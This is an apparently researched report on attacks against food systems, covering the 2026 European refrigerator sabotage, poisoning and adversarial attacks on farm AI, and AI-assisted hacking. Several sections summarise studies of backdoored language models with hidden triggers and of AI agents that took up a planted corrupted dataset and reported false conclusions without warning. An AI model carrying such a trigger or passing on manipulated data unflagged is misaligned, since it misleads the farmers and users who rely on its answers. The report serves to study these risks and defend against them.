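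Reports of the cost disagree, and neither reported figure is audited. ABC News says the Intermarché chain alone reported losses of "tens of millions of euros" in a single day. *French officials blame Iran for refrigerator hacks, vow retaliation* (Satter and Stargardter, 2026) attributes a similar figure to one supermarket owner, who was estimating the national total. If that total was between €20 million and €90 million, the average loss was roughly €30,000 to €130,000 per site, which is plausible for a shop that lost most of its chilled and frozen stock. If Intermarché alone lost that much, the national total must be higher.

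CERT-FR links the same operation to simultaneous attacks on equipment at several small hydroelectric plants in France, which had moderate effects. This makes it harder to treat the case as a cyber version of agroterrorism. The attackers may have chosen supermarkets mainly because they could access so much of the equipment there, and only secondarily because of the food supply.

### The second wave

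Governments had some warning that the attack could be repeated elsewhere. On 14 October, Romania's national cybersecurity agency issued an alert about the French attack, according to *Incident de securitate ce vizează vulnerabilități ale unor instalații frigorifice* (Curierul Național, 2026). The second wave came on the night of 1 to 2 November and may have hit six Romanian shops. *Frigiderele din 6 magazine din România, ale aceluiaşi lanţ de supermarketuri* (Stan, 2026) reported that the shops all belonged to one chain and that their refrigeration equipment had suddenly recorded high temperatures.

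Early reports came from more than 50 shops in Belgium, a "limited number" of smaller ones in Sweden and over a dozen in Ireland, Estonia, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. A week later, Satter and Stargardter put the total at more than 100 establishments. This was far fewer than in October, but the attacks were spread across much more of Europe. Martin (2026), in *France blames Iran for fridge cyberattacks, says some caused fires*, counted at least 11 countries.

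The exact list of victims is still uncertain. Martin includes British meat suppliers among the businesses hit, but DomainTools Investigations' *European Refrigeration Systems Cyber Sabotage* (2026), an analysis by a security company, says that British authorities confirmed only attempted intrusions. The first wave may also have been less confined to France than the official report suggests. ABC News' *European supermarket fridges got hacked. Again. Here's what to know* (2026) says that it reached shops in Belgium and the Netherlands.

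Shop staff could see what was happening but often couldn't stop it. Rickard Nilsson, who manages a supermarket in southern Sweden, told the broadcaster TV4 that heat was blowing into the freezers and nobody could change the temperature. In Belgium, the refrigeration company Sabcobel began sending out technicians at one in the morning. Its chief executive knew of about 20 affected units among the hundreds it manages, and said securing them would require physical changes, not just a software update. Across Europe, shops threw away tons of food worth millions of euros.

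The owner of a butcher's shop in Athens said that someone had raised the temperature of a refrigeration unit to 150°C. Employees who started work at four in the morning noticed, and a technician regained control within two hours. The meat was unharmed, so the 150°C was probably a setting that the unit never reached.

The most serious targets were three sites of France's national blood service, where attackers tampered with cold storage and tried to raise the temperature to extreme levels. They had enough control to threaten the blood, but they could not hide the warming from a separate temperature monitoring system, which DomainTools Investigations credits with preventing the destruction of the stock. Staff moved some of the blood to other cold stores, and the attack did not damage any blood products or samples.

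On 4 November the European Commission, the EU's cybersecurity agency, Europol's cybercrime centre and other European bodies issued a joint statement calling for immediate protective measures.

### Old, exposed and poorly secured equipment

Few dispute that the attacks were possible because the equipment was old, exposed to the internet and poorly secured. Two manufacturers said the affected devices were mostly discontinued products that no longer received security updates. Liz Lloyd, Britain's cyber minister, blamed known weaknesses and "poor cyber hygiene".

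Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen in Switzerland, told the Associated Press that connecting refrigerators lets a chain monitor temperatures in hundreds of stores, save energy, receive alerts before food spoils and have technicians fix faults remotely. The attackers used this connection to cause food waste.

Refrigerators also outlast their software support. A shop has no commercial reason to replace one that still keeps food cold, and EU law will require manufacturers to support such products for their expected lifetime only from December 2027. Nicole Carignan of the cybersecurity company Darktrace said that organisations were spending heavily on AI while the systems that keep food cold often ran on hardware that nobody had funded since it was installed. Darktrace benefits when companies spend more on security, but her description fits what the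 manufacturers said about their own equipment.

Euronews' *Hackers probed Europe’s fridge systems weeks before cyberattacks* (2026) reports that the attackers looked for targets in advance. Experts warned in the article that hospitals and data centres could have similar weaknesses.

### Who was responsible?

As of 2 November, nobody had claimed responsibility for either wave of attacks. Katrien Eggers, a spokesperson for Belgium's cybersecurity centre, told The Record that it might never be possible to identify the attackers. Within a week, two incompatible accounts of who was responsible had emerged.

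On 4 November, two pro-Russian hacking groups, NoName057(16) and Z-Pentest Alliance, reportedly published a video claiming responsibility for the supermarket attacks. DomainTools Investigations considers the claim consistent with the groups' history of attacking exposed industrial equipment. But everything in the video was already public, and no independent forensic evidence connects the groups to the attacks.

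Danish military intelligence says both groups have links to the Russian state. According to a summary by CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU's institutions, the Danish agency in December 2025 blamed Z-Pentest for a destructive attack on a Danish water utility the year before, and NoName057(16) for disrupting websites around local elections. Z-Pentest has therefore probably damaged real equipment before. But the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Pro-Russia hacktivists conduct opportunistic attacks against US and global critical infrastructure* describes the group as claiming industrial intrusions to attract media attention, which gives it a motive to take credit for other people's attacks. The video is weak evidence because it contained nothing new and appeared two days after the story had made headlines across Europe.

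The Kremlin denied any Russian part in the attacks and, on 5 November, called such accusations in the European media absurd and unsupported by evidence (Coșlea, 2026, *După ce s-a speculat că hackerii ruși au încălzit frigiderele și congelatoarele*).

On 9 November, France's CERT-FR instead attributed the October attack to Shahid Kaveh, a unit of the electronic and cyber centre of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. The unit has also operated as CyberAv3ngers, which the US government has linked to attacks on American water utilities in 2023.

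CERT-FR presents its case as a set of clues that point the same way:

- The attackers used the same computer infrastructure to scout other industrial equipment, with techniques that Shahid Kaveh had used since at least April 2026.
- They searched for targets with a tool that the unit habitually uses.
- A propaganda outlet associated with the unit publicised the attack on 13 October, the day after it became known.
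- Investigators found traces of Farsi, the main language of Iran, in the attackers' infrastructure.

Paris prosecutors added that they had found internet addresses linked to devices in Iran.

Most of these clues are weak on their own. Many people can use the same search tool, a careful attacker can plant words in another language, and a propaganda outlet can publicise an attack it had no part in. The shared infrastructure is stronger evidence because outsiders would find it harder to imitate, but France has not published the underlying data in a form that others can check.

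The attack on the Israeli food plant gives the French case some outside support. CERT-FR lists Cyber Isnaad Front, the persona Profero blamed for that attack, among the names used by Shahid Kaveh. CERT-FR also says the unit claimed a campaign in March and April 2026 that affected Israeli refrigeration equipment. If these attributions are right, the unit had attacked food refrigeration twice in the months before October. But the attributions could all be wrong in the same way, since security firms and governments read each other's reports.

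Romania's national cybersecurity director described the incidents as technically unsophisticated and did not suspect a state actor, according to DomainTools Investigations. The company called the method "trivial" and argued that anyone who found the equipment could have done the same.

The attack's simplicity is a good reason for caution about attribution, because many groups could have carried it out, but it is a poor argument that Iran was not involved. States also use simple methods when they work, and the French account describes Shahid Kaveh as a unit that attacks large numbers of poorly secured devices.

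The doubts are much stronger for the second wave, which the French report does not address. Both waves involved similar equipment and a temperature of 50°C, so the same people may have returned, or someone else may have read the news in October and copied them. On the public evidence, France's explanation for October is the best supported, and the culprits in November are unknown.

France has acted as though it is confident, summoning the Iranian ambassador. French prosecutors opened a judicial investigation into the head of Shahid Kaveh and two deputies, and requested international arrest warrants for them. The evidence has not yet been independently scrutinized, but it may be if the case reaches court. Iran's mission to the United Nations did not respond to requests for comment, and Iran routinely denies carrying out cyberattacks.

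The Jerusalem Post's *France accuses Iran of cyberattacks on supermarket fridges, seeks EU sanctions* reported that France would show its evidence to other EU governments and press for sanctions within a month. On 16 November the EU's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, said the EU was preparing sanctions, according to the Danish newspaper B.T.'s *EU forbereder sanktioner mod Iran efter cyberangreb i Frankrig* (2026). Sanctions would show that other governments found the French evidence persuasive, or at least wanted to support France.

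### Was AI a target or a tool?

None of these cases is a confirmed attack on a learned model. The ransomware gangs locked or stole business data. The refrigerator attacks were integrity attacks, but the controllers may have contained no AI. CERT-FR does not mention AI. A large chain might use a model in its energy management, but nobody has reported that the attackers corrupted one.

The NEW Cooperative incident came closest to an attack on farm decision-making, since the systems the cooperative shut down included software that farmers used to manage their soil. Farmers lost access to the software, but the cooperative did not report that anyone had secretly changed the software's advice.

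The lack of confirmed cases is fairly good evidence that attacks on farm AI are not yet common. Attackers have had little need to try something so difficult while old refrigerators and office networks remained easy to reach. The lack of cases is weaker evidence that no attack has happened, because tampering with farm AI can be hard to recognise. People notice a warm freezer by morning, but a farmer whose crop suffers from bad fertiliser advice may blame the weather or the software company. Few farms have the staff to investigate, and a business that did find tampering might keep quiet to protect its reputation.

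Eggers said on 2 November that her agency did not yet know whether the attackers had used AI themselves. She was concerned that cyberattacks in general were increasing, "partly due to the targeted use of AI", and said this change had taken place over the previous six months.

The group that France blames has used AI before. OpenAI said in October 2024 that accounts associated with CyberAv3ngers had used ChatGPT to help plan attacks on industrial systems, including to research possible targets, SecurityWeek reported. If Shahid Kaveh was responsible for the October attack, it is plausible that it used AI again, but the earlier use is not evidence that it did, and an attack this simple would not have required AI.

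## What could corrupted data do to an AI that runs a farm?

Corrupted data could lead a farm's AI to waste water, underfeed animals, miss a crop disease or forecast the harvest incorrectly. Nobody has publicly confirmed such an attack on a working farm, so the evidence comes from laboratory tests and calculations. They leave little doubt that false data can cause errors in the kinds of models that farms use. It is much less certain that false data could ruin a harvest, because on most farms a person, the weather or the limits of the equipment can keep a model's mistake from harming the crop.

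### From false data to a smaller harvest

*A Perspective on Security of Smart Farming* (Li, Liu and Liu, 2025) describes how tampered data can lead to bad decisions about irrigation, pesticides and expected yields. Falsely high moisture readings leave a crop short of water, while falsely low ones lead to overwatering, which wastes water and may waterlog the roots. A feeding model with false weight records may give animals too little, which slows their growth, or too much, which wastes feed. A disease that the recognition system misses keeps spreading, and a false alarm leads the farmer to spray unnecessarily. A false yield forecast may lead the farmer to rent too little storage or promise a buyer more grain than the farm can deliver.

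A falsified input can later become data poisoning. Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025), in *Securing AI Systems*, a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, class the two as separate attacks but describe systems that developers keep retraining on data from daily use. In such a system, a false reading that misleads the model today can end up in next season's training data.

*Investigating The Implications of Cyberattacks Against Precision Agricultural Equipment* (Freyhof, Grispos and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much a farmer would lose if an attack altered the fertiliser rates on an imaginary 100-acre corn field in Nebraska. The estimate uses local soil data and a standard nitrogen formula. Without interference, the field would yield 16,983 bushels. One version of the attack would reduce the harvest by 1,740 bushels (about 10%), and another by 4,291 bushels (about 25%). The smaller loss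 would cost the farmer $13,129, or 12% of what they would have earned after paying for fertiliser.

The true share of profit lost would be higher, because a farmer also has to pay for seed, fuel and land. But the calculation assumes that the attack succeeds and that the farmer never corrects the error, and it involves no AI or field trial. It still gives an idea of what a model working from false data could cost a farmer, since the wrong amount of fertiliser has the same effect on the crop whether the model miscalculated it or an intruder changed the machine's settings.

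### Tests on crop-disease classifiers

Much of the experimental evidence concerns crop-disease classifiers, models that label photographed leaves as healthy or as having a particular disease. Researchers alter the photographs and count how many the model still gets right, so these experiments test falsified inputs rather than data poisoning.

In *AgroPatch AutoStrike for adversarial patch attacks on plant disease detection models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used 21,397 photographs of cassava, a staple crop in much of Africa. Farmers in Uganda took most of the photographs in their own gardens. The team tested five disease detection models, all vision transformers, before and after altering a small part of each test image. The models were right 71% to 85% of the time on the unaltered images. On the altered images, three were right less than 8% of the time, and the other two were right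 25% and 39% of the time.

In early trials by Wu and colleagues, attacks that other researchers had developed on everyday photographs generally left the models' accuracy above 50%, apparently because leaves, soil and shadows make a cluttered picture. The successful attack relied on knowledge of the models' inner workings, and the team tried it only on digital files. They therefore describe it as a worst-case test and say printed or photographed versions still need study.

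Two other experiments reached opposite results. In both, researchers trained a classifier on altered images so that it would learn to cope with them, a method called adversarial training, and both used the same numerical scale for the strength of the alteration. In *An Ensemble Deep Learning Approach for Reliable and Scalable Lemon Leaf Disease* (2026), accuracy on lemon leaves still dropped from 99.6% to 45% at the strongest setting. In *CottonLeafVision* (2026), a cotton classifier stayed near 99% throughout and scored slightly better with the alterations than without them. The training may have helped, but the altered images may also have been too easy to be a serious test.

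Accuracy can fall sharply without an attacker. *AgroVisNet* (2026) describes a classifier for radish, potato and pointed gourd, a South Asian vegetable, that was right 99.57% of the time on clean photographs. Random noise, like the grain in a picture taken in poor light, hardly affected accuracy at low levels, but reduced it to 67% at the third of five levels and 20% at the fifth.

| Crop | Change to the images | Accuracy without the change | Accuracy at the strongest setting |
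|---|---|---|---|
| Cassava (five models) | Deliberate, to a small area | 71% to 85% | 0.3% to 39% |
| Lemon | Deliberate, after adversarial training | 99.6% | 45% |
| Cotton | Deliberate, after adversarial training | 98.3% | 99.1% |
| Radish, potato and pointed gourd | Random noise | 99.6% | 20% |

One reason for such fragility is that a model can learn to rely on irrelevant features of an image. Many classifiers score very highly on PlantVillage, a widely used collection of leaf photographs that mostly have plain backgrounds, but do worse on pictures from natural settings. *TinyCNN* (2026) found that this drop coincided with the model's attention shifting from the leaf to the background.

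*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on sabotaged AI, calls faults of this kind "natural Trojans". Its example is a model that always associates cows with grass. An attacker could exploit such a fault without having planted it, which makes it hard to tell a badly trained model from a sabotaged one.

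*Robust Plant Disease Diagnosis with Few Target-Domain Samples* (2025) showed, using 223,073 leaf images from 23 fields, that ten labelled photographs of each disease from a new location can improve diagnosis there. But a model that relies on so few local examples may also be easier to poison, because three false labels among the ten would corrupt 30% of its local evidence for that disease.

### How little poisoned data can be enough

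Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to control some percentage of a model's training data, which would make larger models harder to poison. In October 2025, the AI company Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published evidence against this assumption for large language models, the type behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Each model's training data contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which taught it to produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared in its input.

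A hundred corrupted documents were too few for the attack to work reliably, but 250 were enough at every model size tested, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning, when developers adapt a trained model to a particular job.

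Developers can fine-tune a general chatbot into a crop adviser. Li and colleagues warn that an insider could poison such an adviser and lead farmers into costly decisions. The experiment supports part of that warning, since it shows that a large amount of clean data does not reliably dilute a small amount of poison. But a farmer would notice gibberish straight away, whereas bad advice about a pesticide dose could look sensible, and the experiment did not test whether 250 documents could produce such advice.

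Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. It also considers access to the training data a bigger obstacle for attackers than the number of documents. The figure of 250 documents can't be applied to a leaf classifier or an irrigation model, because these learn from images or measurements rather than documents.

A model with a hidden trigger behaves normally until the trigger appears, so a farm software company could test it thoroughly without finding anything. Even if the company found the fault, it might not be able to fix it. Reese and colleagues report that removing such a fault completely without damaging the model is still an unsolved problem.

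### Corrupted public datasets

An AI system can also go wrong by trusting a dataset that it finds on its own. In *Distributed Denial of Science*, Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) gave research questions to three AI agents, which are programs that search for data, analyse it and write up a conclusion with little supervision. The agents ran on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The researchers put a corrupted version of a real dataset where the agents could find it, and did not mention it in the agents' instructions.

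In 450 runs, the agents retrieved the corrupted data 84% of the time. In 49.56% of runs, the agent presented a false conclusion without any warning, and in only 6% did it flag the manipulation. The rate of false conclusions ranged from 31% for OpenAI's Codex to 62% for Google's Gemini. It made no significant difference whether the corrupted data contradicted the true finding or exaggerated it. Some agents also found the genuine dataset, but questioned its methods and accepted the fake one. In a second set of runs, a structured check of where the data came from eliminated unflagged false conclusions.

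Gyevnár and colleagues call this "indirect data poisoning", but the agents had already been trained, so the corrupted datasets were falsified inputs rather than training data. The five topics included hiring, traffic policing and the safety of self-driving cars, but not farming. The result would matter most to agronomists and software companies that ask an agent to compare studies such as published fertiliser trials. Someone who knows the crop might reject an absurd answer but would find it harder to spot a modest exaggeration of a real effect.

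### What a median can and can't fix

A defender can limit the effect of a false reading by combining sensor readings with a median instead of a mean. Suppose three soil moisture probes in the same field report 31%, 30% and a false 12%, and the irrigation system waters the field whenever the combined figure is below 25%. The mean is 24.3%, which would start the pump, but the median (the middle value) is 30%, which would keep it off.

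If the 12 is false, the median gives the right answer. With correct readings of 30 and 31, no false third reading can move the median outside that range. A false reading of zero would pull the mean down to 20.3 but leave the median at 30. In general, the median stays within the range of the correct readings as long as fewer than half of the readings are false, so five probes can tolerate two false readings.

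The median doesn't help when the same error affects all three probes. Suppose they send their readings through one device, and an error there lowers each reading by 18. Correct readings of 31, 30 and 30 then arrive as 13, 12 and 12. The median is 12, so the pump runs on wet ground. The readings also agree closely, which makes them look more trustworthy than the original set.

The odd reading may also be correct. If a blocked pipe has left one corner of the field dry, a system that ignores the third probe without alerting anyone will let the plants there wilt. It is safer to use the median for tonight's decision and send someone to check the probe in the morning.

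More sophisticated methods also depend on trustworthy data. *Cyber Security of Sensor Systems for State Sequence Estimation* (Fang, Blum and Bharadwaj, 2025) presents a way to identify and discard only the readings that an attacker has altered. In experiments, it could limit the damage even when the attacker knew about the defence and controlled many sensors. But the method has to learn from data that nobody has tampered with.

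*Data Optimisation of Machine Learning Models for Smart Irrigation in Urban Parks* (2024) describes a different safeguard in an Australian park's irrigation system. When sensor data run short, the system switches to a second model that handles gaps better, and a third model can work from the weather forecast alone. This lets irrigation continue when data are missing, but false readings that arrive on time would not trigger the switch.

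### From the laboratory to the farm

The laboratory results are stronger evidence that a model will give a wrong answer than that a farm will act on that answer. Most farm AI still seems to give only advice, and an agronomist who doubts a diagnosis can inspect the plant.

A farmer can also check a diagnosis by photographing several leaves. The best of the cassava models was wrong on 15% of unaltered pictures. If a classifier with that error rate makes independent errors, the chance that it gets most of five photographs wrong is under 3%. A poisoned model, however, may repeat the same error on all five.

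Weather, soil and equipment also limit the damage. Rain or water already in the soil can make up for a missed watering. A pump can deliver only a limited amount of water in a night, and a sprayer can apply only what is in its tank. These limits protect better against a single large error than against small ones that add up over a season.

Vakhnovskyi (2026), in *Threat Modeling and Attack Surface Analysis of IoT-Enabled Controlled Environment Agriculture Systems*, warns that the settings in an indoor farm could each look normal and still harm the crop. This warning comes from an analysis of a control system made by Vakhnovskyi's company, not from a test on plants. A planned expert review was unfinished when the paper came out.

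Laboratory scores may understate the danger in one respect. Models that do well on tidy photographs make more mistakes in real fields, so a farmer used to those mistakes may not suspect sabotage. *FedXCrop* (2026) cites a review of 145 studies of privacy-preserving or explainable farm AI, which found that few combined accuracy, interpretability and robustness under realistic conditions.

Tests of defences have a similar gap. *Provenance, Not Behaviour* (2026) examines a collection of network attacks that researchers use to test intrusion detectors, and applies it to farms. The collection has only 1,229 records of attacks that can alter sensor readings in transit, although the paper describes these as the most important type for falsified farm data. A detector could therefore score well overall with little training on them.

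How much human checks help depends on how much the system does on its own. The indoor-farm system that Vakhnovskyi analyses has four levels of autonomy. It can monitor conditions, recommend actions, act within set limits or take over optimisation entirely. At the highest level, people may not notice a problem until the plants show damage, and an indoor farm has no rain and often little soil to make up for a missed watering.

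Vakhnovskyi suggests using cameras to compare the crop's actual growth with the growth predicted from sensor readings. Plants respond to real conditions even when the readings are wrong. But if the camera images pass through the same compromised device as the sensor readings, both could be wrong at once, as with the three soil probes.

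## What does each kind of attacker need?

To spread a disease deliberately, an attacker needs some biological skill, access to the animals or crops, and a reason to attack farming. Few people seem to have had all three. An attacker can target a food company's computers remotely and can make money by doing so. AI is reducing the skill and labour that digital attacks require. There is much less public evidence on whether AI makes agroterrorism easier.

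### Who might attack, and why

States have the most skill and money. Mackelprang and Friedman judge that states are better able to develop biological weapons now than in the 1970s, if they are willing to break the treaty that bans them. But a state that spread a contagious disease could not be sure of keeping it out of its own herds or its allies'. States can choose digital targets more precisely, and they can gain access long before they attack. Food and Ag-ISAC's *State of the Threat* (2026) describes Chinese operators gaining access to American critical infrastructure so that they could disrupt it in a later conflict, and also describes their interest in research on seeds and farm chemicals. An intruder with either aim has good reason to leave pumps and feeders running normally to avoid detection.

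Criminals mostly want money, and few care about food in particular. Food and Ag-ISAC tracked 108 ransomware groups across all industries in the first seven months of 2026. Food and agriculture ranked eighth among their targets, with about 5% of the attacks. Most gangs attack the first company they find with a poorly protected system. Mackelprang and Friedman suggest that drug cartels might have the resources to develop biological weapons if it suited them, but they cite no cartel that has tried.

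Ideological groups want attention for a cause, and at least one has destroyed food in a cyberattack. In November 2024 the Cyber Army of Russia Reborn (CARR), a pro-Russian hacking group, attacked a meat plant in Los Angeles. According to the US Department of Justice, the attack spoiled thousands of pounds of meat and triggered an ammonia leak. CARR also damaged the controls of public water systems in several states. CyberScoop reported that the group at times had more than 100 members, some of them juveniles, and received money from a person US authorities link to at least one Russian military intelligence officer. The FBI and two other US agencies rate such groups as less sophisticated than the most advanced hackers, according to a notice from the Virginia Department of Health, so spoiling the meat evidently did not require elite skills.

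Insiders already have access. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, warns that farming's seasonal and transient workforce may raise the risk of sabotage and theft. Insiders who pose a digital threat need not be farmhands. Food and Ag-ISAC reports that people working for foreign states have been getting jobs at food companies. A lone actor without inside access usually has the fewest resources, and may act on a grudge that no intelligence agency would know about.

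The table gives a rough comparison, to which there are exceptions.

| Actor | Usual motive | Skill and resources | Need to be present | Personal risk | Ability to limit the damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | Advantage over a rival, intelligence | High | For disease, usually; for computers, rarely | Low for officials who stay at home | Good with a chosen computer system, poor with a contagious disease |
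| Criminal group | Money | Varied; gangs can buy access from others | Rarely, for ransomware | Depends on whether the home country makes arrests | Can return locked data, but not spoiled food |
| Ideological group | Publicity, support for a cause | Often modest, sometimes with state help | For disease, yes; for computers, no | Rises when members boast | Poor, and some groups want more damage |
| Insider | Grievance, money, outside pressure | Knowledge of the workplace | Usually there already | High, because few people had access | Better on one site than across a network |
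| Lone actor | Grudge, belief, notoriety | Usually low | For disease, yes; for computers, no | High near the scene | Poor |

The last column matters because a disease keeps spreading even if the attacker wants it to stop, whereas a hacker who has locked a company's files can unlock them. Equipment sabotage falls between the two, since the attacker can stop sending commands but cannot undo the damage to meat that has already thawed.

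### If agroterrorism is easy, why is it so rare?

Many writers thought agroterrorism required little skill. The Federation of American Scientists' *Motivational Aspects of Agro-Terrorism* quotes Chalk on the "ease of execution" of agroterrorism, which he thought might make it "perfectly suited" to al-Qaeda's need for cheap, disruptive attacks. The small number of known cases needs explaining, but it does not refute this view.

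One possible explanation is that the work is harder than it looks. An attack may fail most of the time even if each step seems manageable. If an amateur had an even chance at each of five steps, the attack would succeed about 3% of the time. In 1999, drought kept even expert plant pathologists from starting epidemics in their own plots. But the New Zealand farmers who spread a rabbit disease in 1997 were not weapons scientists, so difficulty cannot be the explanation in every case.

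Another possibility is that hardly anyone wants to attack farming. Chalk himself doubted that terrorists would make it their main target. But the Federation of American Scientists points out that the psychological barrier to killing animals or plants is much lower than the barrier to killing people. Mackelprang and Friedman add that a group might see an attack on farming as a way to win publicity and still feel moral, because it would not physically hurt anyone. These are reasons to expect more attacks than have been recorded, at least from groups that object to killing people.

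The digital attacks also provide some evidence about motive. CARR and whoever heated refrigerators in Europe were willing to destroy food, but both also attacked water or power facilities, which suggests that they attacked whatever equipment they could reach. Neither case is evidence of a group so determined to attack the food supply that it would use disease if it couldn't attack computers.

Fear of punishment could also explain some of the restraint. It should affect states most, since they have trade and territory to lose, though Casagrande doubted this in 2000, expecting a state sponsor to escape severe retaliation. Deterrence works poorly on a group that wants the world to know what it did. It is also very hard to confirm, because nobody can count the attacks that people decided against.

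The last explanation is that attacks have happened and nobody recognised them. This is plausible for small attacks, especially failed ones. If someone introduced a disease and it died out, there would be no outbreak to investigate. It is less plausible for terrorism in the ordinary sense, because an attack that everyone takes for bad luck spreads no political message. Any hidden cases are therefore more likely to involve grudges, profit or covert action by a state.

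Difficulty and weak motive together probably explain most of why so few attacks have been recorded. Someone with only a mild interest in attacking farms will give up at the first serious obstacle, while a determined group might get past it. How long attacks stay rare depends partly on whether difficulty or motive matters more, because technical barriers tend to fall gradually but a single group can change its mind in a week. The Federation of American Scientists concluded that no good method exists for assessing the risk, because nobody can reliably anticipate an intelligent adversary.

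### Why cyberattacks are so common

Ransomware attackers want money, and they can extort it from a meat company without going near a plant. JBS paid $11 million after one such attack.

A gang can also make a profit even if nearly all its attacks fail. Suppose it tries 500 companies at a cost of $1,000 each, and two of them pay $400,000 each. It spends $500,000 and takes in $800,000. Someone who fails at a physical attack may have been seen, filmed or arrested, and has to start again with the next farm.

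A hacking method that works on one business may work on hundreds of others that buy the same equipment and software, as it did at about 700 French sites in a single night. Hackers also find out quickly whether an attempt has worked and can adjust the next one, while a person spreading a crop disease might wait weeks and still not know whether they caused the result.

Distance protects attackers less than it used to. Water Online (2025) reported that Dubranova, who was charged over CARR's attacks, had been extradited to the United States and faced up to 27 years in prison if convicted. The four people arrested over the attacks on M&S, Co-op and Harrods were in Britain, where police could easily reach them. Gangs in countries that refuse to extradite them face a much lower risk of prison.

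### Does wanting to be paid limit the harm?

A ransomware gang needs its victim to survive long enough to pay. It also needs a reputation for returning data, since victims would not pay otherwise, and it has reason to avoid a disaster that would prompt a government to pursue it. NEW Cooperative's negotiator appealed to the gang's fear of pursuit by telling it how many animals depended on the cooperative's software.

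The same motive can also make attacks more harmful, since a gang gains by striking when delay hurts most, as the FBI warned after the attacks on grain cooperatives. A gang may also know which files it has locked without knowing which shops, hospitals or farms depend on them. The attack on Co-op left empty shelves on Scottish islands, affecting people who had no part in any negotiation with the company.

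The need for payment probably discourages criminals from trying to cause lasting shortages, but it does little to prevent them from causing one by accident. It does nothing to restrain attackers who don't want money. In a 2022 article in The Conversation, researchers at a US counterterrorism centre wrote that individual farms might be poor targets for ransom but tempting ones for terrorists. They gave no example of a terrorist hacking a farm.

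Extortion with a disease would be less profitable than ransomware because the extortionist could not stop the disease in return for payment. Once it was released, the victim would have little reason to pay. A threat made before release might work better, but most people who have made biological threats had no means of carrying them out.

### How AI is changing cyberattacks

On 1 December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated company network, without human help. AISI had planted a route for the models to find in earlier tests, but not in this one. It spent five months building the network with a security company, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design.

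The models began with a connection to the network but no account on it, and had to take control of the part that held the fictional company's research. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. The median for GPT-6.2 Astra was 15.4 hours and $168. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the network to hold out for much longer.

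The conditions favoured the models in several ways, which Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, sets out:

- AISI had switched off the safeguards that are meant to stop the models from helping with attacks.
- Automated protection was running, but no person or AI was watching for intruders or responding to them.
- One of Windows' built-in protections was off for technical reasons, and the software lacked the latest security updates.
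- A setup error let the models reach protected systems earlier than AISI intended.

The network was also small, with no real users and none of the old equipment that a working business accumulates. The lack of old equipment may have made the test harder than a real break-in. Food companies often run controllers that are years old, and Food and Ag-ISAC notes that a processor cannot stop a line mid-harvest to install an update. But a company's staff might have noticed something during those 15 hours, and the test did not involve pumps, feeders or refrigerators. AISI also did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, who could have steered them past mistakes. The results are strong evidence that AI can do skilled intrusion work cheaply, but weaker evidence about what would happen at a working dairy with staff on site.

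The pace of improvement may matter more than any one test. AISI measures the length of cyber tasks that models can complete reliably by how long they would take a human expert. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and newer models have since exceeded that trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The change in estimate raises the implied growth from nearly threefold a year to almost sixfold.

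OpenAI can put safeguards on a model it runs itself, but safeguards are much harder to keep on a model that anyone can download and alter. AISI found earlier in 2026 that the best downloadable models performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months before. If that gap held, a downloadable match for GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in mid-November, would arrive between March and June 2027. AISI cautions that its finding does not predict whether downloadable models will repeat the most recent jumps.

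Criminals are already using AI. In September 2026, software makers were fixing flaws at record rates, but attacks had not risen comparably (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). On 2 November, Katrien Eggers of Belgium's cybersecurity centre told Martin of "a huge rise" in vulnerabilities that people had used AI to find and exploit. By 24 November, the NCSC had reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Neither agency published a count, and some of the increase could come from investigators getting better at recognising AI's involvement.

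The NCSC added that none of the weaknesses in these attacks were new, and that the AI tools gave attackers no new abilities. The tools made them faster, more persistent and cheaper to run. This is bad for food businesses because most of their weaknesses are old. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC similarly expects AI to make attackers faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals.

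Lower costs could still change whom gangs attack. In the example above, one company in 250 paid, so at $1,000 per attempt the gang needed an average ransom of $250,000 to break even. If AI cut the cost of an attempt to $200, an average of $50,000 would be enough. Farms that were too small to attack profitably in 2022 may then become worth attacking.

AI also helps small security teams sort through alerts and notice unlisted devices, according to Food and Ag-ISAC. The NCSC's Dave Chismon thinks attackers will gain more for now, because they can use AI more freely than a company can on systems it has to keep running. The agency forecasts in *Cyber chief* (2026) that Britain will face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

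### AI and biological misuse

Governments take the risk of biological misuse seriously enough to test for it. AISI has studied more than 30 leading AI systems, and its work covers biology, chemistry and hacking. In October 2026 it reported that developers of downloadable protein models could reduce the risk by leaving some material out of the training data. This worked, but further training might undo it. AISI also tested whether AI agents could rebuild published biological tools from limited information, since restricting access to a tool achieves little if others can easily recreate it.

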